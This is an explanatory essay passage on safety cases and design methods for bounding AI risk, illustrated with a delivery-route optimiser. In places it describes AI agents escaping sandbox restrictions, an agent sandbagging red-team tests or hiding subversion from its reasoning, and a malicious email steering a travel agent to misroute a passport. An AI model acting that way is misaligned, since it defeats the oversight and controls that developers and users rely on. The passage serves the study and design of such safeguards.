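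These answers are reasonable, but a search for defeaters can also become a formality if the people writing the case choose easy ones. The search is likely to work better if people with no stake in the result do it and have the power to stop the project. Good evidence on how well safety cases work is harder to find than arguments for them. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins note in *Safety Cases* that supporters have relied on theories of argument, such as the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's, and on plausible common-sense reasons.

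### Safety cases for frontier AI

AI companies and government researchers have recently adopted the idea for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, announced in *Safety cases at AISI* that it planned to sketch such cases for models more advanced than any that existed at the time, focusing on loss of control and autonomy.

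In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues see safety cases as a way to carry out the plans in developers' safety frameworks, which describe how companies will measure and reduce serious risks. Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Safety Cases* that the cases could help demonstrate safety to decision-makers, and they list open questions about method.

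Researchers have drafted several kinds of assurance case, which rely on different assumptions. A 2024 template is for arguing that an AI model is unable to help much with cyberattacks. The method is to model how an attack could cause harm, derive test tasks from that risk model, and measure how the AI performs on them. If the risk model leaves out a type of attack, there will be no test for it, which is the same problem the dispatcher had.

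*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI agent that might try to leak secret data from the company that runs it. A red team tries to make the agent succeed despite the safeguards. The safety case depends on three claims: the red team has brought out the agent's full ability to leak data, the safeguards will work at least as well in real use as in the tests, and the developers have been cautious in extrapolating from the tests to real use. The argument does not assume that the agent is well-intentioned, but the first claim would be false if a skilled agent deliberately performed badly in the tests.

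Buhl and colleagues (2025) sketched an assurance case for a model trained by debate, in which AI systems argue with each other before a judge. Developers must show that the model has become good at the game, that a model good at the game is mostly honest, that it will stay honest after deployment, and that its users can tolerate some errors. The second claim resembles the premise H(c) ≤ R(c) because both connect a measurable score with something that cannot be measured directly.

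*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to a case about cyber misuse. One claim in the case was that monitoring would detect every novel cyberattack within a day, but the evidence for it faced a defeater. Developers can defeat or mitigate such a defeater, or accept it as a residual doubt. The researchers assumed, for the exercise, that the doubt was minor and concerned only how quickly monitoring would detect an attack. They also found that Bloomfield and Rushby give no threshold for when evidence is strong enough, so practitioners have to set one for each system.

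*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?* raises the same worry about bias in AI, warning that building an argument for safety could encourage motivated reasoning. It quotes the researcher Joshua Clymer, who expects most of the value of safety cases to come from clearer thinking among researchers. He gives the example of a fault too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to occur in deployment. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 uses, a test of 1,000 uses has a 90% chance of finding nothing, yet a million uses would produce about 100 failures. Someone who has to write down why a clean test implies safe deployment will probably notice this gap.

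On 28 September 2026, after several incidents in which its agents escaped their restrictions, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* states that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because unexpected complexity emerges at each new level of capability.

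The documentation covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, summarises the review process in OpenAI's post. A different person writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the case and giving an independent view of the risk, and the training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security vulnerability, might invalidate the case, the company must start a plan to pause all affected runs.

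This last rule allows for the case's assumptions turning out to be false after approval, and specifies what must happen if one does. The dissent is an organised search for defeaters and answers part of Leveson's criticism. But the reviewers work for the company that wants the model, and the guidelines cover only this kind of training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not apply to internal or external deployment.

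The guidelines also include an item called "residual risk completeness". The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, supports the guidelines but worries that this item relies on listing risks, and doubts that following all the guidelines would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence. The worry is more serious here than for van routes. A highly capable agent can search for ways round its restrictions, including ones its developers did not list, much as an optimiser searches for weaknesses in R.

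OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists safety cases among the processes the company has introduced. It acknowledges that the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, showed why developers should not rely only on sandboxes, which are closed environments for running models. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. It has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

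The company has also brought in four outside organisations to examine its models and safeguards. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. The evidence for the second and third claims depends largely on the fourth, because finding no subversion in tests or internal use would mean much less if a model could hide it from its reasoning. Apollo plans to publish its conclusions and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

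## Designs that depend less on a complete model

An assurance case can record how carefully engineers searched for missing harms, but it does not change the optimiser. Several designs change the optimiser, or the system around it, so that a gap in the risk model causes less damage. Each design replaces the premise that H(c) ≤ R(c) with a different one, and this helps only if the new premise is easier to defend.

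### Several risk models, or a deliberate overestimate

The simplest change is to give the optimiser several risk models and admit a candidate only if its estimated risk is within the budget b under every model. The program then compares the highest estimate with b. The original proof still applies because it holds for any R.

The true risk of the chosen route is within the budget if, for each admissible route, at least one model does not understate that route's risk. It can be a different model for each route, so no single model has to be right for every route.

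Suppose a second team uses hospital records to predict injuries to anyone, and its model gives 0.9, 0.8, 4.6, 1.4 and 0.3 per 100,000 trips for routes A to E. Route C now fails because its estimate is 4.6, and the optimiser returns B, whose true risk is 1.9. The higher of B's two estimates is only 1.8, so the premise is false for B. The firm is slightly lucky that the error of 0.1 fits within the remaining budget.

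Adding a model can shrink the admissible set but never enlarge it. If a third team assumed that all drivers were exhausted and multiplied the collision estimates by five, even route E would come to 2.5, and the optimiser would abstain every day. Somebody therefore has to decide which models are plausible enough to include.

Engineers can also build one model that deliberately overestimates risk. Suppose the dispatcher cannot predict pedestrian injuries for each route, but records from many cities suggest at most 0.5 per 100,000 trips on quiet streets and at most 5 on busy ones. If only C uses busy streets, the estimates for A to E become 1.5, 2.3, 6.6, 3.5 and 1.0, and the optimiser returns A. The firm needs no accurate forecast for any street, but it loses three minutes compared with B because the limit of 0.5 is well above B's true figure of 0.1.

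Both methods work only if somebody has thought of pedestrians. If every model omits exhaust fumes, their agreement is no evidence about fumes.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed using conservative models for AI systems in general. Their position paper describes a family of designs with three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings;
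- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a certificate that others can audit, showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For the dispatcher, R is the output of a very small world model, "at most 2" is the specification, and the proved comparison serves as the verifier.

The guarantee can be a proof that the system never breaks the specification or a sound upper limit on the probability that it does. A weaker guarantee is an estimate that would approach a correct limit with enough computation. The world model can be a set of models, and it can allow for Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty that nobody can sensibly express as a probability.

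Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot give such guarantees. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day. A million safe miles are evidence that a self-driving car is safe only while conditions stay the same, and human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them.

Their definition also requires the world model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the safety specification and, if feasible, to overestimate them. The design therefore still depends on completeness, but makes the requirement explicit. The word "relevant" leaves a further gap. If the specification limits only collisions between vehicles, the model need not cover injuries to pedestrians.

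### The dispute over world models

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that strong guarantees of this kind cannot be achieved in the near term. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a verification tool to rule out certain faults in the landing software, but nobody had proved that the rover would land. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so by that estimate even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

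He also argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model. He says that predicting precisely whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 simulated minutes of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a good model, nobody could measure a body's starting state in enough detail. Zac Hatfield-Dodds made a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* and compared the biology required to a thousand years of progress.

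Dickson also criticised a proposal by Steve Omohundro and Max Tegmark. Omohundro replied that physicists already have a complete theory of the forces that matter in everyday life. Engineers have formal models of fluids, materials and circuits that are consistent with it. He added that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design systems to be verifiable.

The reply about physics is weak, because knowing the equations for every particle in a street does not let anyone calculate whether a child will run into the road. Engineers rely on approximations for particular uses, which they check by experiment, and they can omit a harm when they choose what to leave out. Omohundro's point about design is stronger. A locked gate across a street gives a better guarantee than a prediction of what drivers will do there.

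A reader of Dickson's article objected that he had attacked the hardest version of the proposals. Some aims are much narrower, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make listed pathogens. Such a machine would not require a simulated human body, but its guarantee would not cover a dangerous pathogen missing from the list.

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal, answered Dickson and others in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a world model must be sound but need not be exact. A model that only gives an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature can be right without predicting the temperature, and it may need little information about the starting state. She also argues that a guarantee can be probabilistic without being a mere estimate, since one can prove that the chance of some event is at most 1%.

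This answers much of Dickson's case, which treats a precise simulation as the only route to a guarantee, but it does not solve the problem of omissions. Engineers can set a generous limit on a variable they have included, but a generous limit on temperature does not account for pressure if the model omits it. Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot whose designers approximated the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but she acknowledges that it had no certified limit on its error.

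### The revised Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began a programme in 2024 to develop these ideas. It hoped to build consensus that people should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, drops that central aim on the grounds that AI has advanced faster than ARIA expected and that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

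ARIA cancelled the machine learning part of the programme and moved £18 million to tools that help AI agents write formal models and proofs. The first applications are in cybersecurity, which suits proof because engineers can describe a program much more completely than a street or a virus. The thesis does not give the difficulty of modelling the world as a reason for the change, so the change is not a concession to Dickson.

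Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as AI makes proofs easier to produce. The programme is therefore also funding tools that help people find edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. For scientific models of subjects such as ecology or the economy, the thesis suggests that verifying consistency instead of correctness may be necessary.

### Quantilisers

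A different approach limits how strongly the system optimises. *New paper* (2015), a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a program that maximises its stock market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash. The notice announced Jessica Taylor's paper on "quantilizers", which she presented at a workshop in 2016.

A quantiliser needs a base distribution p, which is a trusted way of choosing candidates at random. The dispatcher could use the distribution of routes that experienced drivers pick. The quantiliser ranks the candidates by Q, keeps the best ones until they make up a fraction q of the base probability, and picks among them at random in proportion to their base probabilities. If the last candidate would take the total above q, only the part of its probability needed to reach q counts. At q = 1 the quantiliser chooses routes with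 the same probabilities as the drivers, and as q approaches zero it becomes an ordinary maximiser over the routes drivers use.

Let π(c) be the chance that the quantiliser picks c. It divides the probability of each candidate in the top fraction by q and sets the rest to zero, so π(c) ≤ p(c)/q for every c. Now let k(c) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by k(c) and adding up over all candidates gives

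Σ π(c)k(c) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(c)k(c).

The expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times what it was under the base distribution. The proof uses no other fact about k, so the bound also holds for costs that nobody has modelled or measured. If the base distribution causes a disaster once in a million actions and q is 0.01, the quantiliser causes one at most once in 10,000 actions.

Suppose drivers choose route A on 30% of trips, B on 30%, C on 4%, D on 1% and E on 35%. The table does not account for the collision budget. It shows pedestrian injuries, which neither Q nor R includes.

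| q | Average minutes saved | Pedestrian injuries per 100,000 trips | Bound on injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.2 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 14.4 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 16.7 | 1.67 | 3.77 |
| 0.05 | 18.4 | 3.24 | 7.54 |

The contract's optimiser always returns C, which saves 18 minutes and causes 4.0 injuries. At q = 0.5 the quantiliser saves about four minutes less and causes less than a seventh of the injuries, even though it has no information about pedestrians. It benefits from the drivers' habit of avoiding C, whatever their reasons.

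No rule with the same guarantee can do better on Q than the quantiliser. If a rule made some candidate more than 1/q times as likely as before, all the harm might come from that candidate and the bound would fail. The quantiliser gives the top-scoring candidates as much probability as this limit allows. Conformal Policy Control, the statistical method that limits how much more often a new policy may take any action, uses a similar cap but sets it from measured losses.

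### When the quantiliser bound is not enough

The bound is useful only if the base distribution has low expected harm. If drivers cause some harm once in 100 trips, setting q to 0.01 gives a bound of 1, which allows that harm on every trip. The drivers must also be safe under present conditions. If a school opens on a street they have always used, the expected harm of the base distribution rises, and so does the bound.

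A firm might replace the drivers' records with a program that imitates them. If the imitation gives a total probability of one in 10,000 to routes that no driver would take, and these score highly on Q, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 could pick one of them on 1% of trips. If the imitation always predicts the same route, the quantiliser has nothing to choose between.

Small risks also add up. Under a limit of one disaster in 10,000 actions, the chance of at least one disaster over 10,000 independent actions can be about 63%. The base distribution, at one in a million, would have about a 1% chance over the same number of actions.

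Some harms arise only from a combination of actions. Suppose one van on route C is harmless, but ten in succession would block the way for an ambulance. If drivers each choose C with probability 4%, all ten would choose it about once in 10¹⁴ sets of ten trips. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 chooses C 40% of the time, so it would choose C ten times in a row about once in 10,000 sets. Although it makes each choice at most ten times as likely, it makes this sequence 10¹⁰ times as likely.

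The firm can avoid this multiplication by applying the quantiliser to whole-day plans. The factor of 1/q then limits the total cost of the plan, including any cost that comes from combining choices. But a day in the best 10% of ordinary days usually saves much less time than a day made up entirely of top-10% choices.

A quantiliser also breaks clause 2 of the selection contract, because it does not always return the best admissible candidate. Engineers could replace that clause with a proof that no candidate's probability exceeds p(c)/q. They could keep the risk budget by first removing inadmissible routes from the base distribution. If R admits a share s of the drivers' usual choices, the bound then becomes p(c)/(qs). Here s is 99%, so the bound barely changes. If R rejected 90% of those choices, the bound on unmodelled harms would be ten times weaker.

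### Pessimism about unknown unknowns

Other designs do use world models but allow for doubt about which one is true. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter described one in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their agent gives each model in a large class a prior probability and updates these probabilities as observations arrive. It then collects the most probable models until their combined probability passes a threshold β, and chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest. At any step it may instead hand the decision to a mentor, such as a human expert.

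Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably avoids causing "unprecedented" events of a given kind, even if its designers never listed them. Suppose no van has ever driven on a frozen canal. Consider the true world model and a twin that differs only in predicting that driving on the canal is ruinous. Since nobody has tried it, no observation favours either model, and their relative probability stays the same. If β is high enough, the twin stays in the collection. Driving on the canal then has a terrible worst case, so the agent avoids it.

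The proof requires the class to contain the truth, with a prior above zero, and suitable twins, with priors large enough for the chosen β. If a twin keeps a posterior of 0.1%, a β of 99.9% is enough to retain it. A more unusual event takes longer to describe, so its twin would usually have a lower prior and need a higher β.

The drawback is slow progress, because a more pessimistic agent relies on its mentor for longer. Cohen and Hutter show that the agent eventually performs at least about as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less. But the agent is a theoretical ideal that nobody could run in full.

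It protects against new events but not familiar harms. If human drivers already use route C and injure pedestrians there without anyone recording it, another trip along C has precedent, so the design does not guard against it. A quantiliser has a milder form of the same weakness, because its bound on harm rises with the harm drivers already do.

### A Bayesian guardrail

Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and colleagues studied a similar idea for a separate safety check in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). Before each action, their guardrail estimates how likely the action is to break a given safety specification. It looks for a plausible hypothesis that predicts harm, and can block the action if the predicted harm is too great.

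With enough independent observations, the posterior settles on the true hypothesis, and their cautious estimate is at least as high as the true risk. They also derive bounds for observations that depend on one another. A simplified version of the argument starts from the fact that, if one of the hypotheses generated the data, the probability that its posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. A guardrail that drops only hypotheses below that level therefore has a probability of at least 1 − δ of never dropping the true one. As long as the true hypothesis is retained, the highest risk among the retained hypotheses is at least the true risk.

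The guarantee concerns the hypothesis, not any particular route, so it holds for every candidate at once. An optimiser can therefore search thousands of routes without the optimizer's curse weakening the guarantee.

For the dispatcher, suppose one hypothesis is that R counts everything that matters, and another is that streets like those on C carry four extra pedestrian injuries per 100,000 trips. Collision records fit both equally well, so if the second starts with a probability of 3%, they leave it at 3%. Averaging over the two, as in the formula for doubt about a model, gives C a risk of 1.72, which is low enough for C to be allowed. The guardrail uses the higher of the two hypotheses' risks, 5.6, and rejects C.

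This approach is hard to use when the true hypothesis has a low prior. If that prior is 1% and δ is 5%, the guardrail must keep every hypothesis with a posterior of at least 0.05%, and there can be no more than 2,000 of those. If the prior is one in a million, there can be up to 20 million, and almost any action will look dangerous under at least one of them. A broader class of hypotheses is more likely to include the true one but leaves less probability for it. The class of all computer programs, for example, would include a huge range of possible worlds, but a standard prior for it halves with each extra bit of program length, so a 100-bit hypothesis has a prior below one in 10³⁰.

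The designer also has to know a lower limit on the prior probability of the true hypothesis, without knowing which hypothesis is true. If every hypothesis in the class left out pedestrians, the bound would leave them out too. Computing posteriors over a rich class is also very hard, and an approximation could drop the hypothesis that matters.

### Checking the model at run time

Engineers can watch for signs that a model is wrong instead of allowing for errors in advance. Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced ModelPlex in 2014 for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls a physical process. Engineers first prove that every behaviour their model allows is safe. ModelPlex then derives a check from the model, with a proof that the check is correct. After each interval, the check tests whether the model allows the change from the previous measurements to the new ones. If it does,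 the safety proof still applies to what the sensors report. If it doesn't, the system switches to a fallback, such as an emergency stop. ModelPlex can also check a controller's decisions before they take effect.

The self-driving car's model assumes that the car can brake at 4 m/s² or more, so after a tenth of a second of full braking from 20 m/s, its speed should be at most 19.6 m/s. If worn brakes slow it at only 2 m/s², the sensor reads 19.8 m/s and the check fails.

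Detection may still come too late. If the car detects its worn brakes during a full stop at a red light, it can keep the larger gap of 117 metres from then on. But if it detects them only when the car ahead makes an emergency stop, the gap is already 60 metres too short, even if the warning comes within a tenth of a second. To guarantee safety after a failed check, engineers need a limit on how far reality can depart from the model and a fallback that works within that limit.

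Ammann describes a related arrangement called black-box simplex. A capable but untrusted controller runs the system, and a simpler, trusted one stands by. Before each step, a verifier checks only that the trusted controller could still bring the system back to safety afterwards. The verifier only has to look a few steps ahead, which makes the proof much easier. But the trusted controller must actually be safe, and some harms happen too quickly for it to take over.

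Like calibration, a run-time check can reveal an omission only if the missing factor changes something the sensors measure. A model without ice would fail a run-time check as soon as ice lengthened the braking distance, but a check of speeds and distances between vehicles would pass on every trip along route C.

### Proof-carrying contracts

Current work on AI agents states these remaining assumptions more carefully. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, October 2026) proposes a way to enforce agreements on agents that book travel, make payments or send documents. The agent runs inside a closed environment called the Airlock. Before each use of a tool, it must supply a proof that the contract will still hold throughout the operation, in every case that the tool's model allows. A small program checks the proof, and the Airlock carries out the operation only if the proof is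 correct.

The paper's example is a travel contract with a budget of 2,000 euros, a minimum hotel rating of 7 out of 10, and a rule that only the consulate may receive the passport. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agent's owner a commission, but the hotel is rated 5, so no valid proof exists and the booking does not go through. If a malicious email then leads the agent to try to send the passport elsewhere, the Airlock blocks that too, without having to detect either the bribe or the trick.

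Ciliberto and colleagues first prove that the contract's recorded state always satisfies its terms, whatever the agent tries. They then prove separately that this keeps the world safe. Besides a sound checker and an Airlock that works as specified, the argument relies on three assumptions about models and the world:

- Coverage: the model of each tool allows for everything the tool might do, including changes that other people make while it runs.
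- Fidelity: the records remain a valid description of the world. The ledger, for example, never shows less than the real charges.
- Adequacy: whenever the records describe the world validly and satisfy the contract, the world is safe in the sense that the parties have specified.

For a budget, the last step is arithmetic. Real spending is no more than recorded spending, which is no more than 2,000 euros, so real spending is at most 2,000 euros. The developers have checked proofs of their results in Lean.

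For the dispatcher, this separation would help if "safe" meant that injuries to anyone stay within the budget. An engineer who tried to prove adequacy would find that the records contain nothing about pedestrians, and the proof would fail. If "safe" meant only that collisions stay within the budget, the proof could succeed even though the records still omitted pedestrians. Ciliberto and colleagues accept that proving adequacy does not settle whether the definition of safety is right. For example, a travel contract might require a flight and a hotel without requiring the dates to match.

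They suggest using AI agents to search for outcomes that satisfy a draft contract but that its parties would dislike. This could expose a mismatch between the flight and hotel dates before anyone signs. They have not yet evaluated the idea. The search also may not help people outside the agreement, whom the parties may have no reason to consider. For example, a firm and its customers may agree on a delivery service without considering pedestrians.

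A practical drawback of the guarantee is that it blocks harmless actions when the agent fails to find a proof in time. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore want any evaluation to report completed tasks and rejected requests as well as violations.

### Guarantees, assumptions and costs

These designs can be combined. A firm could sample from its drivers' usual routes, reject any route that at least one of several risk models puts over the risk budget, and monitor the van on the road. Of the guarantees in the table, only the quantiliser's covers every harm without anyone having to model it, and that guarantee depends on how much harm the drivers already cause.

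| Design | Guarantee | Remaining assumption | Cost in quality or abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several risk models, or an overestimate | The true risk of the chosen candidate is within the budget. | For every admissible candidate, at least one estimate is no lower than the true risk. | The optimiser rejects safe candidates and may abstain. |
| Guaranteed safe AI | The system meets its safety specification, or breaks it with at most a stated probability, according to the world model. | The specification captures the harms that matter, and the world model covers every relevant effect. | Wide safety limits rule out useful actions, and some systems are too complex to model. |
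| Quantiliser | The expected value of any non-negative cost is at most 1/q times its value under the base distribution. | The base distribution is safe enough now, and harms do not build up across separate choices. | The average quality is lower than a maximiser's. |
| Pessimistic agent | The agent probably does not cause unprecedented events of a given kind. | The model class contains the truth and suitable twins, with large enough priors. | The agent defers to its mentor often at first and may avoid useful novelty. |
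| Bayesian guardrail | With high probability, the cautious estimate is at least as high as the true risk. | The truth is among the hypotheses, and its prior is not too small. | A broad class of hypotheses can block almost every action. |
| Run-time monitor with a fallback | While the checks pass, the measured behaviour fits the verified model. | The sensors measure what matters, and the fallback still works when a check fails. | False alarms and fallbacks interrupt normal service. |
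| Proof-carrying contract | The contract holds throughout, and the world is safe in the specified sense. | Coverage, fidelity and adequacy hold, the Airlock works as specified, and the definition of safety includes the harms that matter. | The Airlock blocks harmless actions when the agent cannot prove them safe in time. |
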